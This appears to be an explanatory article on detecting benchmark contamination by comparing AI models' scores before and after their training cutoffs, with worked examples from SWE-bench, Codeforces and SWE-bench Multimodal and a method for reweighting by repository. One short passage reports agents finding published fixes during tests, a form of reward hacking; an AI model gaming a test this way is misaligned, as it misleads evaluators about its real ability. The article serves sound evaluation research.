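# Comparing benchmark scores before and after a model's training cutoff to detect contamination, and reweighting for changes in the mix of tasks

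## How the comparison works and what it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. A high score shows skill only if the model worked the answers out. Large language models learn from text, much of it from the public web, where many benchmark tasks also come from. Their training data may therefore contain benchmark tasks, their solutions, or text close to them, which researchers call contamination. To check for it, an evaluator can split the tasks at the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contain little or no material, and see whether the model does better on the older tasks.

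### A software task and its leaked solution

A fault in Django, an open-source Python framework for building websites, shows how a solution can leak into training data. Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported on 8 June that Django's login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The fix added two lines that stop the process if the username or password is missing. Django's public issue tracker links the report to the code change and explains why the change was made.

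The report and its repair later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, released in 2023. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. It must then write a change that passes hidden tests. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks it solves.

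If a model's training data include both the report and the code change, the model has seen the question and its answer. If it then reproduces the two lines from memory, the resolve rate goes up, but the increase doesn't measure programming skill. This kind of contamination is called solution leakage. A model that had seen only the report would also be contaminated, but it would still have to find the fix. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between "input" and "input+label" contamination.

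OpenAI looked for such recall in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. Given the Django task's identifier and a fragment of its title, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote out the two missing lines. OpenAI counts this as the exact fix, although the model put the lines slightly too high in the function. This is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the fragment contains half the answer and a programmer who knows Django might guess the rest. Guessing is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3 Flash's output on another Django task. Given only the identifier, the model reproduced details of the issue text, the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

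Training on text related to a solution can also help a model pass the tests. In a third Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traces this information to the release notes.

Probes like these detect leaks one task at a time. The date comparison is meant to estimate how much of a model's average score depends on recall, which the probes don't measure.

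### From dates to a gap

The evaluator first gives each task a date, the day its solution became public. Tasks with a date before the model's training cutoff are pre-cutoff tasks, and the rest are post-cutoff tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on all of them, averages the scores on each side, and subtracts:

raw gap = average pre-cutoff score − average post-cutoff score

A model cannot have memorized a fix published after its training data ended, so the evaluator uses its average score on post-cutoff tasks to estimate its skill without leaked fixes. The raw gap is the pre-cutoff average minus the post-cutoff average, and the evaluator treats a positive gap as a sign of leakage.

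Let L be the number of points that leakage adds to the pre-cutoff average, and let D be what the pre-cutoff average minus the post-cutoff average would be if nothing had leaked. Apart from chance variation, the raw gap equals L + D, so treating it as a measure of leakage assumes that D is zero.

L is an average over leaked and unleaked tasks, so the gap can be small even when the model recalls a few tasks almost perfectly. For example, if a tenth of the older tasks leaked, and leakage raised the model's chance of success on each of those from 40% to 90%, L would be only 5 points.

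Evaluators use this indirect method because they usually cannot check the training data themselves. Someone who has the training text can search it for the benchmark. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 did this by looking for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training data. Outsiders have no such text for most leading models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of that summary, faults it for describing no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl. Readers cannot tell from the summary whether a particular Django fix was in the training data.

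The date comparison needs only the tasks, their dates, the model's training cutoff and permission to run the model. Ravaut and colleagues call plotting scores against time the most straightforward performance analysis for detecting contamination. They also point out that it needs a steady supply of new tasks, and that coding scores do not always fall on later material.

### What has to hold

The inference rests on four assumptions:

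- The evaluator knows the model's cutoff.
- The date on each task is the date its solution became public.
- Nothing from after the cutoff entered training.
- The tasks on the two sides are otherwise alike.

Mistakes about dates mostly hide leakage, because they bring the two averages closer together. Leaked tasks wrongly placed after the cutoff raise the average that is supposed to be clean, and unseen tasks wrongly placed before it dilute the effect of leakage on the other average. Differences in the kinds of tasks on each side are a more serious problem, because they can create a gap when nothing leaked or cancel one when much did.

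The right date for a task is not always obvious. An issue may stay open for years, so an evaluator who dates the task by the original report may treat a solution as old when it appeared only after the cutoff. Using the benchmark's release date can cause the opposite error. A model trained on text up to 2022 predates SWE-bench, but it could have learned the Django fix from Django's own pages. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination, in which the benchmark's source material leaks even though the benchmark itself does not. Even the date when maintainers accept a fix can be too late, since anyone can read a proposed change to a public project as soon as its author submits it.

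### Which cutoff?

Some developers publish two cutoffs for one model. Anthropic gives a "training data cutoff", which is the end of the date range of the training data, and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* includes only the January date, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* includes only the July date. Two evaluators using different pages could therefore disagree about whether tasks from February to July 2025 fall before or after the cutoff.

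Some evidence favours January 2025 as the working cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with less training data from the months between then and July. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) changed the names, story and examples in programming-contest problems while keeping the underlying problems the same. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse on the new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the reworded problems from September 2024 to January 2025, but its score hardly changed on those from January to April 2025, a period almost wholly between its two cutoffs. The evidence comes from 342 problems and does not carry over to other models, since Gemini 3 Flash lost points in both periods.

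For newer models the two dates often coincide. Both are May 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and June 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Even then, some training data may be newer than the stated cutoff. According to the training summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic collected some of the model's data as late as July 2026, two months after the stated cutoff and in the month of the model's release. Text collected in July may be older than July, but the company also lists preference data for reinforcement learning, and chats and coding sessions that users agreed to share. Developers typically use such material after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and a coding session from June could well contain a fix from June. Partly for this reason, Angulo and colleagues regard stated cutoffs as unverifiable and think "unknown" is often the accurate entry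 in a report on contamination.

When the developer discloses no cutoff, an evaluator can ask the model, but its answer may be unreliable. Arjmandi (2026) asked for the cutoff in *Harness or Model?*, a comparison of coding agents, to check which model was answering. DeepSeek's model gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 on different occasions, and Arjmandi treated such answers as advisory only.

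To select tasks, Arjmandi used a list of documented training cutoffs, fixed before the first scored run. Arjmandi added 30 days to the latest cutoff, 31 January 2026, and admitted only contest problems published after 2 March. This margin gives some protection if a documented cutoff is wrong by a few weeks. It would not have covered the six months between the two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that case, it is safer to exclude the disputed months or report them separately.

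An agent can also find the published fix during the test, on the web or in the repository's stored history. Jain found this in many runs in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Comparing scores from before and after the training cutoff is not designed to detect it.

### A gap without leakage

The comparison also assumes that the tasks from before and after the cutoff are alike, and more accurate dates don't make them so. In an invented example where this assumption fails, a benchmark takes its tasks from two code repositories. The model resolves 60% of the tasks from the easy repository and 20% of those from the hard one, both before and after the cutoff. Nothing has leaked, and only the task composition (the share of tasks from each repository) changes.

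| | Easy repository | Hard repository | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pre-cutoff tasks | 45 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 50% |
| 100 post-cutoff tasks | 15 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 30% |

The raw gap is 20 points. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the model had memorised many of the older tasks.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide leakage. Suppose the easy repository supplies 25 of the 100 older tasks and 75 of the 100 newer ones, the hard repository supplies the rest, and leakage raises the model's success rate on older tasks by 20 percentage points in both. The model then resolves 20 of the 25 older easy tasks and 30 of the 75 older hard ones, or 50% overall. On the newer tasks it resolves 45 of 75 easy ones and 5 of 25 hard ones, also 50%. The raw gap is zero despite the leakage.

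In both versions, comparing scores within each repository gives the right answer, which is no gap in the first and a 20-point gap in the second. Statisticians call such subgroups strata. Reweighting gives the tasks before and after the cutoff the same mix of strata, so the gap between the overall averages matches the gap within each repository. It can correct only for recorded differences between the tasks.

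Repositories are the easiest difference to see, but newer issues may also be longer or concern code that is harder to change. The quality of the tests may vary too. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, it found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. If faulty tasks are more common on one side of the cutoff, scores on that side will be lower regardless of what the model remembers. A model may also have a legitimate advantage on matters close to its cutoff, called a recency effect, without having seen any answers.

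### How often evaluators report a date check

Few evaluation documents give readers enough information to judge any of this. In an audit from August 2026, Angulo and colleagues gave two outside coders 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. After three documents dropped out, the coders took the first capability score in each of the remaining 38 and recorded what information the document gave about it. A control for dates counted as fully reported if the document related a training cutoff to the dates of the tasks, split the tasks by date, or used tasks written after the cutoff.

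Three of the 38 documents (8%) met that standard, and all three were benchmark papers. Another three (two system cards and one third-party report) mentioned the subject without the required detail, for instance by stating a cutoff without relating it to the tasks. The audit may have missed some good practice, because it counted a document that checked dates only for a later score as having no check. But the standard also admits benchmarks made up entirely of new tasks, which have no pre-cutoff tasks to compare against, so fewer than three documents may have compared results before and after the cutoff.

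## Codeforces and Project Euler: the first large test, on GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, early users noticed that its success on programming problems seemed to depend on when the problems were published. The model had a training cutoff of September 2021. The engineer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and keeps past problems online. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported He's result and added a test with a narrower range of dates, using problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September and none published after 12 September.

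Chance is not a plausible explanation for He's result, even with only twenty problems. If age made no difference, all ten successes would fall on the ten old problems about once in 185,000 tries. The weak point was that nobody had checked whether "easy" meant the same level of difficulty in both periods.

AI Snake Oil also looked for direct signs of memorization. When given the title of a Codeforces problem, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have learned the link in training. That shows contamination, but a model can memorize where a problem appeared without memorizing its solution.

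Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) started from He's report and from a blog post by Chris Cundy, who had found that GPT-4 had memorized numerical answers from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* they treated the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a natural experiment, because it divided thousands of problems into those the models had probably seen and those they probably had not.

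### One source on both sides of the cutoff

Most benchmarks are released all at once, so each falls entirely before or entirely after a given model's cutoff. Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff then requires two different benchmarks, which may differ in much more than their dates. Codeforces has released problems steadily since 2010, and Project Euler since 2001, so the format and the method of checking answers stay roughly the same across the cutoff.

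Roberts and colleagues collected problems from both sites up to mid-2023. They left out Codeforces problems that had no English version or needed live communication with the site's server. The GPT-4 analysis covered 6,693 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For Project Euler the numbers were 765 and 72.

The models gave one answer to each problem. On Codeforces, the answer was a program, which the researchers ran on the site's test cases. They measured the pass rate, the share of a problem's tests that the program passed. This is more lenient than a resolve rate, because a program that fails most of the tests still gets partial credit.

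On Project Euler, the models had to state the answer directly, usually a single number. People normally write a program to find it, so a correct answer to a hard puzzle suggests the model recalled it. The site publishes no official solutions, but models could have learned the answers from an open-source collection like the one Roberts and colleagues took them from.

Two further measurements describe each problem:

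- **Difficulty** is the site's own rating of how hard people find the problem. Codeforces ratings run up to 3,500 and Project Euler's from 5 to 100.
- **GitHub presence** is a count of how often the problem's name or ID appears in public code repositories that mention the site. Repeated mentions in one repository all count.

GitHub presence is a rough proxy for the number of copies of a solution in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI could measure. A repository may name a problem without solving it, and some repositories may contain solutions that don't mention the problem's name.

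### How the regression works

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several measurements at once. Roberts and colleagues used this one:

DV ~ (Difficulty + GitHub Presence) × postCutoff

DV, the dependent variable, is the outcome, and postCutoff is 0 for older problems and 1 for newer ones. The model uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 37% pass rate means odds of 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when a measurement rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no association, and 1.10 means the odds rise by 10%. Difficulty and GitHub presence enter as natural logarithms, so a one-unit rise means the rating or count is about 2.7 times as large.

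The multiplication sign adds what statisticians call an interaction. It lets difficulty and GitHub presence have different effects on the two sides of the cutoff, which amounts to fitting two equations:

before: log odds = a₀ + b₀ × log(difficulty) + c₀ × log(GitHub presence)

after: log odds = a₁ + b₁ × log(difficulty) + c₁ × log(GitHub presence)

If solutions leaked through GitHub, problems with more mentions should have higher pass rates before the cutoff, so c₀ should be positive. After the cutoff, mentions should make no difference, so c₁ should be zero.

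This pattern is stronger evidence than a raw gap. Anything that makes newer problems harder for a model will produce a raw gap, but it need not change how mentions relate to success among problems from the same period. c₀ could be positive without contamination, perhaps because people more often copy problems that have standard solutions, and models find those easier. But that advantage should persist after the cutoff, so c₁ would be positive too.

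Including difficulty also deals with one change in the mix of tasks. The regression fits a curve of success against difficulty on each side, so an evaluator can compare old and new problems with the same rating, even if hard problems are more common on one side. The coefficients for GPT-4 on Codeforces imply these pass rates for a problem with 100 GitHub mentions:

| Difficulty rating | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
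|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | about 52% | about 32% |
| 2,400 | about 16% | about 13% |

Most of the drop is therefore among easier problems, and a shift towards higher ratings cannot explain it. Unlike reweighting by stratum, this method does not require sorting the problems into groups. But it assumes that the log odds are linear in the logarithm of the rating, and it adjusts only for the difficulty that the rating captures.

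### What Roberts and colleagues found

On Codeforces, GPT-4's pass rate was 37% for problems from before the cutoff and 16% for problems from after it, a raw gap of 21 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's pass rate fell from 27% to 13%. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and site | GitHub presence, before | GitHub presence, after | Difficulty, before | Difficulty, after |
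|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.044 (1.038–1.050) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) | 0.084 (0.082–0.087) | 0.204 (0.183–0.228) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.023 (1.017–1.030) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) | 0.115 (0.112–0.119) | 0.228 (0.202–0.257) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.476 (1.127–1.947) | no estimate | 0.145 (0.104–0.196) | no estimate |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.274 (0.954–1.714) | no estimate | 0.166 (0.117–0.228) | no estimate |

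GPT-4 on Codeforces fits the leakage pattern best. More mentions are associated with a higher pass rate before the cutoff but not after it, and the two intervals are well apart. The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is much weaker. Its association after the cutoff is not statistically significant, but the interval contains the entire pre-cutoff interval, so the data do not show that the association changed. Roberts and colleagues base their conclusion about memorization on GPT-4, the only model whose intervals do not overlap.

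They also tested Google's Code Bison, with an assumed cutoff of February 2023. Its odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.033 for problems from before that date and 1.023 (interval 0.978 to 1.071) for problems from after it. There were only 217 later problems, too few to show whether the association had disappeared or stayed the same.

Neither GPT model solved any of the newer Project Euler problems. When every attempt fails, mentions cannot predict success, so we cannot tell whether the association disappeared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the result was not significant even before the cutoff. The method works only if the model can solve some unseen problems. Later systems can do so in programming contests, including one covered by Willison (2025) that solved 10 of 12 problems in a live five-hour contest.

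The association with GitHub mentions is also small. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, a thousand times as many mentions would raise a 37% pass rate only to about 44%. That increase is a third of the raw gap. Mention counts are a rough measure of exposure, so they tend to understate the real effect of copies in the training data. The odds ratio is therefore better as a sign that leakage occurred than as an estimate of how many points it added.

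The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The regression treats each test case as a separate trial, but one program produces all the results for a problem. Its tests tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials would. The contrast for GPT-4 is large enough that it would still be clear with somewhat wider intervals, though it is unclear how much wider they could be.

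### Asking for titles and tags

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the problems. They gave each model the site's name and a problem's ID, asked for the title, and scored the title word by word. For Codeforces, they also gave the title and ID and asked for the problem's tags, which are short labels such as "graphs" that describe how to solve it.

A problem's presence on GitHub was not significantly associated with how well either model reproduced its title, on either site. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the odds ratio was 1.010 (0.994–1.026) before the cutoff and 1.005 (0.982–1.028) after it. If the models had learned solutions from repositories that name the problems, they should have reproduced the titles of much-copied problems better.

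Tags gave no support either. GPT-4's odds ratios were 0.991 before the cutoff and 0.999 after it, neither significantly different from 1. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-3.5-Turbo recalled tags slightly less well when a problem had more mentions (odds ratio 0.959, with an interval of 0.942 to 0.976). For later problems, the number of mentions made no difference. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy a problem's tags with it, because the tags are not part of the main description.

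The title test was probably too insensitive to be strong evidence against leakage. For a problem rated 1,700 with 100 mentions, the fitted equations predict that GPT-4 gets about 28% of the title words right if the problem predates the cutoff and 26% if it came later. GPT-4 could not have seen the later problems, so nearly equal results mean the test is mostly measuring something other than memory, perhaps lucky guesses at common words.

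### Other explanations for the pattern

Newer problems had less time to collect mentions on GitHub. Roberts and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, dates the GitHub counts to July 2023 for Codeforces and September 2023 for Project Euler. A contest problem from June 2023 had about a month to collect mentions, while one from 2015 had eight years. The counts therefore measure popularity less well for newer problems, which alone would push the odds ratio for later problems towards 1. The counts for older problems are flawed too, because they include copies made after the cutoff, which the models could not have learned from.

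A problem's age could also create the association before the cutoff. Older problems have had longer to gather mentions, and the regression includes only whether a problem came before or after September 2021. If problems at any given rating became steadily harder for models between 2010 and 2021, the oldest would have both the most mentions and the highest pass rates, even with no leakage. The newer problems span less than two years, so the same effect would be small among them. Adding each problem's publication date to the regression would help separate the effect of age from that of exposure.

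AI Snake Oil's informal test is useful because a slow drift would not make a model stop solving easy problems within a week in September 2021. However, the article does not give the number of problems used in the test.

Difficulty ratings may also drift. They reflect how people perform, so if contestants improve, a new problem rated 1,200 may be harder than an old one with the same rating. Roberts and colleagues found a change in the problems that the ratings might not reflect: the median length of a public test input, one shown on the problem's page, rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Some inputs bundle several small cases, and a program must get all of them right to pass. Running a control model with a later cutoff on the same problems could show how much harder they had become.

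The available tests changed as well. Codeforces has both public tests and private ones, and the private ones can be seen only by opening an accepted submission. The researchers had private tests for 92% of the older problems but only 59% of the newer ones. The GitHub result does not depend on this difference. GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.044 before the cutoff and 0.997 after it using only private tests, and 1.043 and 0.998 using only public tests.

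Roberts and colleagues also checked whether the mix of difficulty ratings had shifted. They sorted the Codeforces problems into four bands, obtained a chi-squared statistic of 0.073, and concluded that there was no significant shift. However, the test appears to use each band's share of the problems, when it should use the number of problems. If so, the correct statistic for the 1,378 problems is about 100, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The mix probably did change, which makes the regression's adjustment for difficulty more important.

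OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some material from after the cutoff, and Roberts and colleagues think the same may be true of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They suggest this could be why GPT-3.5-Turbo's odds ratio stayed slightly above 1 after the cutoff, although chance would explain that equally well. Such material tends to hide leakage, so it cannot explain the difference between GPT-4's results before and after the cutoff.

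### Comparing whole datasets

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared scores on datasets from before the cutoff with scores on different datasets from after it, a comparison Roberts and colleagues had avoided. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, in which a model assigns a label to a piece of text. They looked for a broader kind of contamination, in which a model has trained on examples of the same task, even if it has not seen the test answers.

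In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released before the model's training data ended. In the other 56, it was released afterwards. Li and Flanigan found that models beat the majority baseline (the score from always giving the most common label) significantly more often in the first group.

Because the tasks don't come from a shared source, the argument depends on the datasets being equally hard. Li and Flanigan removed some tasks known to be difficult for language models, then tested the rest with a smaller model trained separately for each task. Its accuracy was almost unrelated to the datasets' release year (R² = 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This supports the assumption of equal difficulty, but 16 datasets is a small sample, and tasks that are equally hard for a specially trained model may not be equally hard for one working from a prompt.

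The mix of models also differed between the earlier and later pairs. Four of the 12 models had training data ending in 2019 or 2020, so all seven of the newest datasets came after their cutoffs. Those four account for half of the later pairs but about a quarter of the earlier ones. If these models were generally weaker, the later pairs would look worse even without contamination. To avoid this problem, Li and Flanigan also compared old and new datasets within each model, and still found a significant difference at the 95% level.

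Release dates can also mislead. The researchers who created FOMC, a financial dataset, tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and OpenAI may have trained later versions on what they submitted. GPT-3 models did notably well on this supposedly unseen dataset. Li and Flanigan therefore also used other checks, such as asking models to produce training examples, and described the comparison by date as "high recall, but low precision". The comparison is likely to catch contamination that raises scores, but it also flags differences with other causes.

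## SWE-bench Multimodal: reweighting by repository

Roberts and colleagues could adjust for difficulty because Codeforces rates its problems. Bug reports have no such rating, but evaluators know which code repository each one came from. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used that information to correct a comparison across a training cutoff. Their AI systems solved a larger share of the newer tasks than of the older ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. But most of the newest tasks came from one repository on which the best system did unusually well, and that could have hidden some leakage.

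### The tasks and the systems

SWE-bench Multimodal uses the same format as SWE-bench, but its tasks come from JavaScript software for purposes such as drawing maps, diagrams and web pages. Every task has an image or video in its bug report or tests.

Yang and colleagues started with about 135,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 17 popular repositories. Only 1,478 had a linked issue and a working link to an image or video. They could install the code and run the tests for 679 of those. After they dropped tasks with erratic tests and 24 that looked impossible, 619 remained. They set aside five repositories for development and used the other 12, with 517 tasks, as the test split.

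These filters sampled each project's history unevenly. Of the 54 tasks from lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, 25 date from 2018 or earlier. The publishing tool quarto-cli has 24 tasks, none from before 2022. Any comparison by date therefore also compares different mixes of repositories.

The researchers ran three kinds of system on the test split:

- **SWE-agent M** gives the model a command line, a browser and an image viewer, and lets it choose its own steps.
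- **Agentless JS** takes the model through a fixed sequence, in which it finds the relevant files and then writes the fix.
- **RAG** (retrieval-augmented generation) gives the model files picked out by a keyword search and asks it for a fix.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, SWE-agent M resolved 12.2% of the tasks, Agentless JS 3.1% and RAG 6.0%.

### A rise that looks like evidence against leakage

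Yang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the year the project fixed the issue. SWE-agent M with GPT-4o resolved 11.7% of the tasks from 2021, 19.8% from 2022, 20.0% from 2023 and 53.8% from 2024. GPT-4o's training cutoff is October 2023, so leakage should have made the rate fall in 2024, other things being equal.

The tasks from 2024 had a different mix of repositories. Eight of the 13 came from openlayers, a library for interactive maps. SWE-agent M resolved 51.9% of all openlayers tasks, but only 1.5% of those from carbon, IBM's design system and the largest repository in the test split.

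| Repository | Tasks | Tasks from 2024 | SWE-agent M | Agentless JS | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openlayers | 79 | 8 | 51.9% | 3.8% | 30.4% |
| bpmn-js | 54 | 0 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| prettier | 13 | 1 | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| lighthouse | 54 | 0 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| highlight.js | 39 | 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| carbon | 134 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| next | 39 | 2 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Five others | 105 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

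Openlayers makes up 15% of all tasks in the test split but 62% of those from 2024. This change in the mix would sharply raise the 2024 average for SWE-agent M even if the agent did equally well on old and new tasks within every repository.

It isn't obvious why openlayers is so much easier, since its fixes aren't especially short. Its median fix edits 32 lines, compared with eight for grommet, a web-design framework. SWE-agent M solved none of the 21 grommet tasks. Grouping tasks by the length of the fix would therefore put easy and hard ones together, which is a good reason to group them by repository instead.

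Yang and colleagues write that openlayers has by far the highest resolve rates under both SWE-agent M and Agentless, but their results by repository support this only for SWE-agent M. Agentless JS did better on lighthouse and the diagram editor bpmn-js than on openlayers. A large increase in openlayers tasks should therefore raise the Agentless JS average very little.

### Working the correction by hand

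The correction gives the older tasks the same mix of repositories as the newer ones:

reweighted pre-cutoff rate = sum over repositories of (share of post-cutoff tasks) × (pre-cutoff resolve rate)

The result is the score one would expect on the newer tasks if the system resolved the same share of tasks in each repository as it did before the cutoff. An ordinary pre-cutoff average uses the same resolve rates but weights each repository by its share of the older tasks.

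The 2024 counts and the rates in the table above are enough for an approximate version:

| Repository | Share of 2024 tasks | SWE-agent M's resolve rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| openlayers | 8/13 | 51.9% | 31.94 |
| carbon | 2/13 | 1.5% | 0.23 |
| next | 2/13 | 0% | 0.00 |
| prettier | 1/13 | 7.7% | 0.59 |
| Total | 13/13 | | 32.76 |

With the 2024 mix of repositories, the expected resolve rate is about 32.8%, versus 12.2% for the whole test split. SWE-agent M scored 53.8% in 2024, so the change in mix accounts for about half of the gap between 12.2% and 53.8%.

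This is only an illustration, because the repository rates cover all years and so include the 2024 tasks. A proper calculation would use rates from before the cutoff, but the difference here is small. SWE-agent M solved seven tasks from 2024. At least four of them must have come from openlayers, because over all years it solved only two carbon tasks, one prettier task and none from next. Removing the seven from the repository rates, in any combination that fits those totals, gives an expected rate between about 30% and 32%.

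### The published comparison

Yang and colleagues used only pre-cutoff rates in the calculation and divided the tasks at October 2023. The last two columns of this table show how much of the rise in each system's score comes from the change of repositories and how much remains.

| System, with GPT-4o | Pre-cutoff | Pre-cutoff, reweighted | Post-cutoff | Rise from composition | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
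| SWE-agent M | 11.0% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 16.6 points | 19.5 points |
| Agentless JS | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| RAG | 5.0% | 13.6% | 41.2% | 8.6 points | 27.6 points |

Reweighting shrinks SWE-agent M's gap from −36.1 points to −19.5, so the change in repositories explains a little under half of the raw gap. For RAG, it explains about a quarter. The gap for Agentless JS hardly changes, as expected from its mediocre score on openlayers. All three systems still do better after the cutoff than before it, so Yang and colleagues conclude that their analysis gives no indication of solution leakage.

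The post-cutoff percentages match 8, 1 and 7 solved tasks out of 17, of which 13 are from 2024 and four from late 2023. At the reweighted rates, the systems would be expected to solve 4.7, 0.5 and 2.3 tasks. SWE-agent M's remaining rise of 19.5 points is therefore about three extra tasks, and chance can easily produce much of that. The three systems' results are not independent evidence of a rise, because all three used the same model on the same tasks.

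The split in the last two columns follows from simple algebra. Write s for a repository's share of the tasks and r for the system's resolve rate in it. Adding and subtracting the reweighted rate, which is the sum of s_post × r_pre, gives:

post-cutoff rate − pre-cutoff rate = sum of (s_post − s_pre) × r_pre + sum of s_post × (r_post − r_pre)

The part with s_post − s_pre is zero if the mix of repositories stays the same. The part with r_post − r_pre is zero if, within every repository that has newer tasks, the system does equally well on tasks from before and after the cutoff. Leakage would make r_post − r_pre negative, so the remaining rise is the part relevant to contamination.

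Demographers have long used this arithmetic to compare death rates. A town full of retired people can have a higher death rate than a town of students even if its death rate is lower at every age. Direct standardization corrects for this by applying each town's death rates by age to the same age structure. Reweighting by repository is the same method, with repositories in place of age groups and the mix of post-cutoff tasks as the common structure. Evelyn Kitagawa's *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955) shows how to split a difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a remainder. Kitagawa preferred to average the two populations' weights, so that neither served as the standard. Yang and colleagues could not have done that, because they lacked post-cutoff tasks from many of the repositories.

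### Why the weights run only one way

The post-cutoff scores can't be reweighted to the pre-cutoff mix, even though the result would describe the benchmark as a whole instead of the few unusual tasks at its end. The calculation needs a post-cutoff resolve rate for every repository, and most repositories have no post-cutoff tasks. Only openlayers, carbon, next and prettier have tasks from 2024, and the four tasks from late 2023 can add at most four more repositories. The syntax highlighters highlight.js and prism have no tasks from 2023 or 2024, so we don't know how GPT-4o would have done on new ones.

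Even when a repository has a resolve rate for the newer tasks, that rate may be based on very few of them. Carbon makes up about a quarter of the older tasks, so its rate would get about a quarter of the weight, but it has only two tasks from 2024. If SWE-agent M had solved one of those two, the calculation would use a 50% resolve rate for Carbon, even though SWE-agent M solved only two out of 134 tasks there.

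The missing condition is common support, which requires every stratum that receives weight to have tasks on both sides of the cutoff. The direction of reweighting that Yang and colleagues chose meets it comfortably for the repositories with 2024 tasks. Before 2024, openlayers had 71 tasks, carbon 132, next 37 and prettier 12.

The adjusted comparison measures leakage only in repositories with newer tasks, weighting each by how many it has. Openlayers gets at least 8/17 of the weight, while highlight.js and prism get none, so any leaked fixes among those two repositories' 77 tasks would not affect the result. This omission matters little for SWE-agent M, which solved only one of the 77, but a stronger system might have solved many of them.

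The choice of mix matters most when the gap differs between strata. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, provides an example with 40 tasks. It groups them by difficulty and reports the scores in each group before and after the cutoff. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards an agent for making correct claims and for not missing any. An agent called OpenHands, using OpenAI's o4-mini, scored as follows:

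| Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 22.5 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | −5.0 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | −7.9 |

Reweighting to the mix of newer tasks would give a positive gap, suggesting leakage, if most of them were easy, and a negative gap if most were hard. Either figure would be correct, but it would hide the fact that the gap has opposite signs for easy and hard tasks. With so few tasks, this difference may be due to chance, and the score for newer easy tasks has a reported spread of 21.4 points either way. *FIRE-Bench* found no consistent advantage for older tasks at a given difficulty.

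Publishing the scores for each stratum alongside the weighted average lets readers see such patterns. Yang and colleagues give each repository's resolve rate for the whole period but do not divide it at the cutoff, so readers can see that openlayers tasks are easy but not how much easier the newer ones are.

### What changes inside a repository

Reweighting treats all the older tasks from a repository as interchangeable. If a repository's tasks become easier over time, that change still contributes to the rise in scores that remains after reweighting, and it can cancel the effect of leakage.

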